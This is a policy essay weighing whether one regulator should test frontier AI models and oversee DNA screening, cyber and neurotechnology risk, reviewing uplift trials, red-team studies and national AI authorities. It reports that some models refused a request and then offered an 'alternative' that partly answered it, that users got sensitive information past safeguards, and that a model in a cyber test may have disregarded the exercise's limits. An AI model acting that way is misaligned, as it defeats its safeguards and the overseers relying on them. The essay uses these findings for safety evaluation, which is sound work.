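NIST will gain most from testing AI models and DNA screening software in one place if the same people can do both jobs. Economic theory couldn't establish how much work these fields have in common, but experiments give some idea. They measure convergence risk, and the lists of people who ran them show what expertise is needed to measure it. That expertise bears more directly than the results on who should regulate the risk.

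### Novices in a real laboratory

Worries about AI and pathogens grew in early 2025, when AI models began to outscore biologists on written tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgment that a chatbot may not be able to teach.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest randomised trial on this question. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups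 worked without teachers on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded in either group, the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

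In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks. They estimate that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, which would mean about two more successes per hundred novices than the internet group's 6.6%. The AI group also got further before failing, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

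This was much less than experts had predicted. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts for the core tasks were 12% without AI and 27% with it. A regulator that employed excellent virologists and relied only on their estimates of a model's danger could therefore have been badly wrong.

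Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and people who used AI more did no better at the one task where the researchers could check this. Today's models are stronger and people have had more practice with them, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

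The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR argues that money is less of an obstacle than finding excellent staff, especially people who can organise such a study. The organisers have to get ethics approval, recruit and pay volunteers, keep the laboratory safe and stop the judges from learning who used AI. This work is closer to running a medical trial than to programming or inspecting a DNA supplier.

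A conclusive trial would need groups about four times the size of Active Site's. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate requires about 320 people in each group. Few agencies could justify that expense alone. But METR points out that most of the costs are fixed, and that adding another AI model is easy once the participants are there. This is a good argument for a single national trial centre serving both AI and biosecurity officials, whether or not they work for the same regulator.

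### Biology on a screen and on paper

AI helps novices much more when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. The AI group also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but this comparison somewhat favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

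The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so a model's test score does not measure how useful it is to a person. Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude in their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that AI so far helps mainly with digital work. They caution against comparing effect sizes across such different studies, and they cite a later analysis arguing that people overstate the difficulty of hands-on laboratory work. If AI does help mainly with digital work, physical controls still offer a lot of protection. Chan and colleagues regard DNA synthesis as a critical control point because a design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes the molecule.

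Amazon tested people on planning attacks, a task between answering questions and working in a laboratory. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people with little or no relevant training wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased AI model and others used only the internet. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

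The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically clear, amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a new plan with AI and when they revised an old one. The biology results, from 139 participants, did not meet this standard. Only the radiological plans did, and Amazon then changed the model until it no longer exceeded the threshold. The standard could miss a smaller but real effect, and Amazon was testing its own product. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

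Gupta and colleagues needed 11 or 12 technical experts for each of the four fields. The radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people, but the chemists and biologists were separate. Another 32 specialists in terrorism, organised crime and similar subjects worked across the fields. Knowledge of how attackers behave therefore seems easy to share, unlike most knowledge of particular weapons. An AI regulator that merged with a biosecurity agency would still need chemists from elsewhere.

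### What specialists notice in newer models

The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so for current models we depend more on tests by developers and their contractors. In its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

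These judgments rest partly on the opinions of small panels. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median helpfulness score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemistry experts thought it was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, but another gave it 0. With so few people, the result can depend heavily on whom the company invites.

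Anthropic also reports an exercise in which biologists with PhDs worked alongside experts in using AI. Five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists instead. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

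Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but the exercise suggests that AI may let a regulator rely on fewer narrow specialists. However, the specialists noticed a drawback missing from the model's output. In other tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward. Because a regulator's testers work mainly to catch mistakes, they may need specialist knowledge even after the people they regulate no longer need it.

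SecureBio had about a week in April 2026 to test OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. The model outscored every human expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests. Three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours talking to it. SecureBio found that the model sometimes refused a request and then offered an "alternative" that solved part of the original problem. A tester who only counted refusals would have recorded these answers as safe. Only someone who knows the biology can recognise that such an alternative partly answers the request, which is a strong reason for an AI testing body to have biologists on its own team.

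The biologists also need help from people who understand AI models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, though SecureBio kept control of the methods. A government tester that relied on such suggestions would have trouble telling whether a low score came from a weak model or poor advice. It would therefore want its own AI engineers, and a biosecurity agency is unlikely to have many.

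### Models trained on biological data

Biological AI models pose different risks from general chatbots. A chatbot might help a beginner do something experts can already do, whereas a biological model might help an expert design something new. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested. The closest result so far is the working viruses mentioned earlier, which infect only bacteria.

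Testing a biological model takes people with different skills. Many of these models don't hold conversations, so a tester can't ask a dangerous question and see whether the model refuses. Someone has to judge whether a sequence the model produces would work, which takes expertise in computational biology and sometimes a laboratory. To test Mythos 5.1's ability to design RNA, Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that had given the same challenge to 57 people skilled in machine learning for biology. A government would compete with such companies for the same people.

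It would also have far more developers to track. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. The survey team examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those they rated potentially dangerous were fully open source, so anyone could download and modify them. Safeguards on open models are easier to remove. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later trained it on such viruses, which partly undid the precaution, although the resulting abilities were modest.

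So far governments have concentrated on testing chatbots. Pannu told Congress in December 2025 that CAISI was working with AI companies to test whether chatbots could contribute to biological threats, but that biological models had not been tested in the same way.

General AI models and biological design tools are becoming harder to separate. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that general AI agents can increasingly operate biological design tools by themselves, which makes those tools accessible to more people. SecureBio already tests for this with nine tasks in which an agent has to plan a protein design, choose suitable biological models and use them. GPT-5.5's ability was hard to measure because it often refused. If agents keep improving, testing a frontier model properly will include testing what it can do with biological models built by others.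 That is a reason for one body to test both kinds of model, even if another agency regulates laboratories and DNA.

### Tests of hacking ability

An AI model's hacking ability is easier to measure than its ability to help with biology, because the model can attempt a whole attack inside a simulated network. AISI reported the cost of only one GPT-6.2 Astra run, which was about $50, while the laboratory trial cost about $12,400 per participant. The $50 excludes the work of building the network, but testers can then repeat the attack as often as they like. They also measure what the model does by itself, so the result doesn't depend on how well a novice has learned to use it.

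The results of these experiments change quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT that the testers could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's well-defended simulated network every time.

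Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It concluded that the model's jump in developing exploits, which turn a software flaw into a working attack, was real and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Reports of new flaws rose sharply after Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Spending on the search also rose, so it was hard to say how many of the flaws people would have found with the same money but without the model.

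Analysts on Epoch's review had to choose fair comparisons and notice that spending had changed at the same time as the model, which took little hacking skill. AISI's November test needed people who know how real attackers move through a network. An AI regulator would want both skills, but only the second is common in a cyber agency.

Companies also need security specialists to decide when a result should change their plans. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to get this rating, in September. Deciding what counts as "well-defended"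 takes experience of real defences, which an AI laboratory may not have.

Defenders also still need people. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (May 2026), early users said that much depended on experts who could direct the models and check their findings. A hospital that learns of a hundred possible flaws has to work out which are real and which it can fix without interrupting care. Testing a frontier model doesn't give a regulator any special insight into that decision.

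In October 2026 AISI published an account of a cyber test that also produced a finding about the model's behaviour. In such a case, security specialists can establish what a model did and whether it harmed anyone, but they may not be able to establish why. The model could have misunderstood the limits of the exercise or disregarded them, and both could lead to the same action. Finding out which happened takes alignment researchers, who study whether models do what people intend. They can, for example, rerun the test with clearer instructions and see whether the behaviour changes.

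The *System Card* raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about model behaviour in cyber evaluations. An agency with only security staff might have treated these incidents as badly run tests, and one with only alignment staff might have misjudged how serious the attacks were. The incidents are some of the clearest evidence that a testing body needs people from both fields, but they don't show that the same body should tell water utilities how to protect their networks.

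### Decoding speech and intent from brain signals

Most neurotechnology experiments are attempts to help people who can't speak. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in his brain. When he tried to speak, software turned the signals into text, with up to 97.5% of words correct from a vocabulary of 125,000. The result is excellent, but it comes from one person who practised for months.

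More worryingly, a device could pick up words that someone never meant to say. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford University reported in *Cell* on four people with implants who imagined speaking without trying to move. The system decoded their imagined speech from a large vocabulary with up to 74% accuracy. It could also pick up some of the counting that participants did privately during another task. The researchers showed that a device could stay off until its user imagined a password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time. The device maker has to build this safeguard, and an AI company could do little to provide it.

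Decoding language from brain activity without surgery is possible but much less accurate. At the University of Texas at Austin, Jerry Tang and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of three people for 16 hours each and reconstructed the gist of stories they heard. Participants could defeat the system by thinking about something else, and a decoder trained on one person worked badly on another. In 2025, researchers at Meta used a different kind of scanner to work out what 35 volunteers were typing. The error rate averaged about 32% of characters and was 19% for the best participant. Both methods depend on large, expensive machines, so a consumer headset could not do the same today.

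In these studies, most of the risk comes from small specialised models and the recordings that train them. Card's team used a general language model only to help choose the most likely sentence, and that model was openly available and far smaller than a frontier model. A better language model might guess more words from a noisy signal. But it can't recover much that the sensors didn't record, so better sensors and longer recordings probably matter more.

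Companies and regulators don't seem to regard neurotechnology as a frontier AI risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the dangers covered by major companies' safety frameworks and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. The list includes weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation, but not neurotechnology. A frontier model might help someone hack an implant, which would be serious for the patient. AI testers could check for that in their ordinary hacking tests, and the device maker would have to fix the flaw.

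### Which skills carry over

The comparison below separates general chatbots from models trained on biological data, because they need different testers.

| Field | Measured overlap with AI | Skills shared with AI testing | Skills not shared | Where the remedy lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: general chatbots | Large on a screen (4.16 times as accurate); uncertain in the laboratory (1.42 times, range 0.74–2.62) | Virology, running trials, knowledge of attackers | Inspecting laboratories, checking who orders DNA | AI developers and DNA suppliers |
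| Biology: models trained on biological data | Working viruses that infect bacteria; no published case of a new human pathogen | Computational biology, use of AI agents | Laboratory safety rules | Many small developers, and DNA suppliers |
| Cybersecurity | Break-ins on 12 of 12 runs against a well-defended simulated network | Simulating attacks, finding flaws, monitoring AI agents | Getting operators to install updates, restoring networks after an attack | AI developers, software makers and network operators |
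| Neurotechnology | Up to 97.5% of words correct with an implant (one person), mostly from specialised models | Machine learning, statistics | Surgery, medical device safety, privacy law | Device makers and companies that hold brain data |

Nearly all the skills the fields share are used to find out what a model can do. The other skills are mostly used to get people outside the AI industry to act on the findings. Cybersecurity overlaps most with AI, because people who can carry out practice attacks on a network can also judge a model's attack. Neurotechnology overlaps least, because a machine learning specialist would still have to learn nearly everything about implants.

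### From overlapping risks to a single regulator

Overlapping risks alone don't justify a single regulator. Experiments can provide some evidence about how remedies in different fields interact, but almost none about whether a single regulator would choose between those remedies better than separate agencies would.

The strongest case for a single regulator is in biology. Suppose an attacker needs a workable plan, DNA from a supplier and success in the laboratory, and the overall risk is the product of the three probabilities. If an AI model raises the chance of a workable plan from 5% to 20%, the risk quadruples. It would fall back to its original level if the model were changed so that it no longer helped, or if DNA screening stopped three-quarters of the dangerous orders that now get through. Screening would also protect against open models, which no company can recall. A single regulator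 could compare the costs of these remedies.

This argument supports putting frontier AI and DNA screening under one regulator, or at least requiring their two regulators to decide together, but not adding the rest of biotechnology. It also depends on the regulator having power over DNA suppliers. In the United States, that power is still largely missing when suppliers sell to private customers.

The same argument is weaker in cybersecurity, which has no equivalent of the DNA supplier. Protection depends on software makers fixing flaws and a huge number of operators installing the fixes. A regulator could give them more time by delaying a model, so it needs to know how quickly they can act. It could learn that from a cyber agency without taking over the agency's powers. In neurotechnology, regulators seldom have to choose between remedies, because changing a frontier model would do almost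 nothing to protect brain data.

The experiments also show that organisations can pool expertise without merging, because most of the teams included more than one organisation. Amazon's researchers worked with a consultancy, Nemesys Insights. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, worked with SecureBio on the screen-based trial. Anthropic used tests that SecureBio had developed with Deloitte and another contractor. These arrangements can work quickly, as SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 shows, though perhaps only when the people already know each other. However, we hear mainly about the collaborations that succeeded, and agreeing on a test is easier than agreeing on whether to delay a product worth billions of dollars.

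None of these studies compares one regulator with two, but a government could run that experiment fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign officials to joint teams or to pairs of separate teams with a duty to consult each other. Every group would get the same file on a fictional model that helps with both pathogens and hacking, including a few misleading test results. Judges who didn't know how the officials were organised could then score which dangers each group missed, how long it took to act and whether it found the cheaper remedy. Anthropic's crop exercise took each team 16 hours, so dozens of groups could take part for much less than the cost of the laboratory trial. A short exercise could not show whether one of a joint regulator's duties would lose money and attention over ten years, but it would test the claim that a joint regulator is better at catching risks where technologies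 overlap.

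## How today's AI authorities combine AI with other duties

Some governments have assigned AI oversight without first running an experiment to compare joint and separate regulators. Italy gave AI oversight to its cybersecurity agency, Germany's cabinet chose the network regulator, Spain founded a new agency, and Australia plans to found one. The United States and Britain test frontier models but have no national AI regulator. The most important facts about each body are whether it can give orders to the companies that build frontier models and how much of its staff and budget goes to AI.

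| Authority | Other duties | Power over frontier developers | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) | Cyber defence, enforcing cybersecurity law | None over their models; it can inspect and fine over AI products | No new money for AI; up to 669 staff for all duties |
| Germany: Federal Network Agency | Electricity, gas, telephones, post, railways, online platforms | None over their models; AI products only | About 3,000 staff for all duties |
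| Spain: AI supervision agency (AESIA) | None | None over their models; AI products only | A small agency with its own budget |
| European Union: AI Office | Promoting and funding AI | Can demand information and test models; the Commission can restrict models and impose fines | More than 125 staff, many of them not enforcing anything |
| China: Cyberspace Administration | Censorship, data protection, cybersecurity reviews | Public chatbots need its approval | No separate figure for AI |
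| United States: National Security Agency (NSA) | Foreign intelligence, protecting classified networks | None under the 2026 executive order, which is voluntary | No separate figure for AI |
| United States: CAISI | None, but its parent institute sets standards in many fields | None; it tests by agreement | Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024 |
| Britain: AI Security Institute (AISI) | None | None; it tests by agreement | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
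| Australia: planned AI safety regulator | Not announced | Would enforce binding standards with fines | Not announced |

### Italy's cybersecurity agency

Italy comes closest to combining AI oversight with cybersecurity. Law 132/2025, which took effect in October 2025, divided AI duties between two existing agencies. Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025) explains that the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) promotes AI and accredits the organisations that certify AI products. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) became the main market surveillance authority, the EU AI Act's term for a national body that inspects AI systems and can impose penalties.

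This partly separates promotion from policing, a separation the Atomic Energy Commission lacked. But the law also makes the ACN responsible for promoting AI where it concerns cybersecurity, and the two agencies will jointly run a scheme in which companies can try out AI systems under supervision.

A decree had to fill in the details, and the cabinet approved a draft on June 10, 2026. The government explains the draft in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). The ACN would be able to demand information, inspect premises without notice and check how companies test AI in real conditions. The largest fines, for practices that the AI Act bans, would reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to ADVANT Nctm's *AI* (2026).

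The ACN would still share AI with several other authorities. It would supervise programs that rank job applicants, while the Bank of Italy would supervise those that decide who gets a bank loan, and the data protection authority would supervise high-risk systems that police use to assess suspects. For products with their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys, the ACN and the product's usual regulator would act together. The industry ministry would convene a meeting if they disagreed about who was in charge. In *Italia steps up efforts on the AI Act*, P.Sol. expects overlaps and describes tension between ministries throughout the drafting. This supports Freeman and Rossi's view that putting duties in one agency doesn't remove the need for coordination.

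Money is the bigger worry, because the Italian government's *Relazione tecnica* (2026), a report on the draft decree's costs, states that every authority must do its new AI work with existing staff and funds. AgID is so short of both that it has repeatedly asked for more. The data protection authority, Garante Privacy, calls its own funding insufficient in its opinion on the draft, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026).

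The ACN is better off, because its budget has grown steadily since it opened in 2021 and it could have up to 669 staff in 2026. But that ceiling covers all its work, so it doesn't show how many people will inspect AI. The government argues that the new duties resemble the ACN's old ones and that existing teams can absorb them. This is only partly convincing, because the AI Act requires high-risk products not only to resist hacking but also to have good training data, accuracy and human oversight. Network security specialists have no special skill in judging, for example, whether a program treats job applicants fairly.

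The ACN received its AI powers in October 2026, the same month as the deadline for thousands of Italian organisations to meet basic requirements under the EU's main cybersecurity law, which the ACN enforces. The theory of mission dilution predicts that the ACN would prioritise cybersecurity over AI, because cybersecurity deadlines are closer and cybersecurity failures are easier to see.

The other main objection concerns independence, because both agencies belong to the government and the ACN answers to the prime minister. Cleary Gottlieb reports that the European Commission, in a formal 2024 opinion on the law, wanted AI supervisors to be as independent as the data protection authority. The draft decree strengthened this objection by leaving the details of how the ACN uses its inspection powers to a prime ministerial decree, although the ACN would propose the text. Law 132/2025 also lets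 the state invest up to €1 billion in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies, so the ACN might have to fine a company that the government partly owns.

Citing urgency, the government sent the draft to parliament in July without waiting for the opinions of the ACN, AgID or the data protection authority. The data protection authority approved the draft eleven days later on several conditions, including that it could issue its own AI guidelines and take part in the testing scheme whenever a project used personal data.

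The final version, Legislative Decree 179/2026, took effect on October 23, as Quotidiano Sanità's *AI. Dal 23 ottobre in vigore il nuovo decreto* (2026) confirms. A month later the ACN published advice on protecting companies and infrastructure from the risks of AI agents, according to Zazoom's *Cybersicurezza Acn indica come proteggere aziende e infrastrutture dai molteplici rischi* (2026). The advice is useful, but a cybersecurity agency would probably have published it even without its AI duties. No AI inspection or fine by the ACN seems to have become public in the decree's first six weeks, which is unsurprising. The harder test will come when the EU's rules for high-risk products start to apply, which the EU has postponed to between December 2027 and August 2028.

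### Germany's network regulator and Spain's AI agency

Germany's cabinet approved a bill in February 2026 that would make the Federal Network Agency the main AI authority. The agency already regulates electricity, gas, telephones, post and railways, and it coordinates enforcement of EU law on online platforms. It has experience with large companies and technical rules, but few of its staff have needed to study AI. In July 2025 it opened a help desk that explains the AI Act to businesses, especially small ones.

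Under the bill, an independent chamber inside the agency would supervise AI in sensitive areas such as policing, migration and the courts, an arrangement similar to the separate bureaus described earlier. Germany's data protection authorities objected that this work should have gone to them. Independence was already an issue in 2021, when the EU's highest court ruled that German law gave the government too much control over how the agency regulated energy networks.

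Spain instead created a single-mission agency, AESIA, by royal decree in 2023, before the AI Act was final. It opened in 2024 and has since published practical guides for companies. Although AESIA has only one mission, it is not independent of the ministry that promotes Spain's digital economy, to which it is attached. A 2025 bill would also leave AI in banking, policing and elections to the authorities that already oversee those fields.

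The three countries chose very different lead agencies, but sector regulators keep part of the work in all of them. AI is used in lending, lifts and police files, so a national authority for AI products has to work with the regulators of those areas. Frontier AI is different because only a few companies build the models, so one body can deal with all of them.

### The EU AI Office

In the European Union, the European Commission has exclusive powers over general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. National authorities, such as Italy's cybersecurity agency (ACN), generally supervise AI products. However, the AI Office also supervises products that a developer builds on its own model, so it, not the ACN, would deal with OpenAI about ChatGPT.

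Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other authority in the table has such powers over American frontier developers.

The AI Office covers several dangers without regulating the neighbouring fields. For example, it has no authority over gene synthesis companies. Its 2025 code of practice for developers lists four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. To pool the expertise needed to assess them, the AI Office offered outside specialists contracts worth about €9 million, with separate lots for each danger.

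Besides regulating AI, the European AI Office funds research, supports European AI companies and encourages businesses to use AI. Its staff of more than 125 covers all of this work. If the office decided to withdraw a popular model, European businesses would be slower to adopt AI, which the office is also meant to promote. Carrigan's findings suggest that combining regulation with promotion does more harm than combining two kinds of safety work.

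The AI Board, a committee of national representatives, helps coordinate the system. The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the Board discussed both the Commission's enforcement and a new action plan on cybersecurity and AI at its September meeting. The EU is thus linking the two fields through a plan and a committee without reassigning regulatory powers. Enforcement is only four months old, and a serious investigation of a frontier developer would probably take much longer.

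### China's internet regulator

The Cyberspace Administration of China has more power over AI services than any of the bodies above. It is a government regulator and a Communist Party office, and it also handles online censorship, data protection and cybersecurity reviews. Under rules it issued with six other agencies in 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. By the end of 2024, companies had registered 302 generative AI services. None of the Western authorities has a comparable record of approving products.

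A 2024 technical standard, which companies used to prepare for assessment and approval, lists 31 risks. The list starts with content that violates "core socialist values," including incitement to overthrow the state, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and privacy violations. Under the same standard, developers should also pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but it covers these only in general terms. A 2025 government framework gives more weight to those dangers and to loss of control, though companies don't have to follow it.

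The agency had spent a decade removing forbidden content from websites, and it tested chatbots mainly for such content. This is probably the clearest case of an agency's main mission shaping what it tests AI for, but it isn't proof, because the party's leaders would want political controls on chatbots whichever agency was in charge.

### Executive Order 14409 step by step

The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives security agencies the central role and sets out a process that a developer would go through.

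1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. They must consult NIST and several White House offices.
2. The test has a threshold, and a model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director makes this decision after consulting CISA and others.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would count.
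4. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that the partners can use the model to strengthen their defences early.

Every step involving a developer is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The 30 days run before the release to partners, not the public release, which could come much later.

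The government can also influence developers outside the voluntary process. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This may make developers less willing to refuse a request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) goes further and calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

Outsiders can't check how the process works. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft and that the White House met its August deadline. But the White House planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still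 unpublished in September, and Conner was still complaining about the secrecy in October. The largest developers therefore helped shape rules that independent researchers, smaller companies and allied governments had not seen.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test would help developers train models to pass it and might also help attackers. But the Federation of American Scientists criticises letting the NSA's director both set the standard and apply it, and secrecy makes that arrangement harder to defend. Many regulators do both. The FDA, for instance, writes its criteria for new drugs and judges each drug against them, but companies, doctors and courts can read those criteria and challenge a decision that ignores them. The Federation also points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a hospital or small bank that wanted early access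 would not know how to qualify.

### Whether the security agencies narrowed the task to hacking

The order's threshold depends only on hacking ability. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, calls this focus understandable but argues that the government should also count chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and the ability to speed up AI research. It also argues for covering models that a company uses only internally, because companies often run their strongest models in-house long before releasing them.

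This narrow focus on cybersecurity seems to have come before the choice of agencies. The White House was already considering an order on AI and cybersecurity in early May, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and then assigned the work to agencies that knew the subject. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* traces the approach back further, to the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the cyber strategy of March 2026. A test that the NSA helps to design will also naturally measure hacking, because the agency has many experts on hacking and little reason to employ virologists.

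The choice of agencies probably matters more for future models. If a model gave dangerous help with pathogens but was mediocre at hacking, someone would have to persuade the NSA to build a test for a danger outside its expertise, or persuade the White House to give the job to someone else. Biologists at the health department would have no formal role in making that case, because the order doesn't list their department among those the designers must consult.

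The NSA's duties also conflict. It breaks into foreign networks and protects American classified ones, so when it finds a flaw in common software, it can either exploit the flaw or have it fixed. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. By then hackers had obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and others used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. In 2013 a presidential review panel recommended making the NSA's defensive branch a separate agency, but in 2016 the NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive branches.

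The hacking ability that makes a model dangerous also makes it valuable to the NSA. Three days after the order, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the best frontier models widely available to their staff. The 30 days of access could therefore serve both to test a model and to start using it. This wouldn't necessarily make the NSA too lenient, since designating more models would give it early access to more of them. The more likely problems are that too little of the 30 days goes to testing and that the NSA delays reporting some of the flaws a model finds.

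### CAISI and the American states

CAISI tests for a wider range of dangers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with it in May 2026, and it renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios. HPCwire's *Commerce's CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Testing Pacts* (2026) reports that the new agreements cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that CAISI will receive versions of the models without safeguards. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations when the agreements were signed, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026).

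Two US government bodies, the NSA and CAISI, now assess frontier models for hacking ability, but only one body routinely assesses whether they could help with pathogens. Landau's argument for backups suggests that the second hacking assessment is worth having, provided that the NSA and CAISI design their tests separately. But a mistake about pandemic risk would do far more harm, and the government has no equivalent backup for its pathogen assessments.

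The breadth of CAISI's testing is some evidence that a tester's parent organization affects what it tests. CAISI belongs to a standards institute with laboratories in biology, chemistry and computing, so adding another field doesn't conflict with its purpose. But being part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, also has drawbacks. When the department renamed CAISI in 2025, it told the office to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The same small office therefore has to find dangerous faults in American models while defending the companies that make them against foreign regulation.

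CAISI also has little money. The $10 million that Congress allowed its predecessor in 2024 would have paid for about five laboratory trials like Active Site's. Neither CAISI nor the NSA can compel a developer to cooperate under these arrangements.

So far, states have written the binding American rules for frontier developers, and they have assigned the work to agencies with little connection to AI. California's 2025 law requires developers to report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods, and leaves fines to the attorney general. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, puts an AI office inside the department that regulates banks and insurers. Both states needed an existing agency and don't seem to have expected much shared expertise, though New York's financial regulator has experience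 enforcing cybersecurity rules on large companies.

### Britain's testers and cyber defenders

Britain keeps AI testing and cyber defence in separate organisations, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The two work closely together, as they did on the hacking test of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI also works with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI and with the defence ministry's science laboratory, so it can draw on several departments without taking over their duties.

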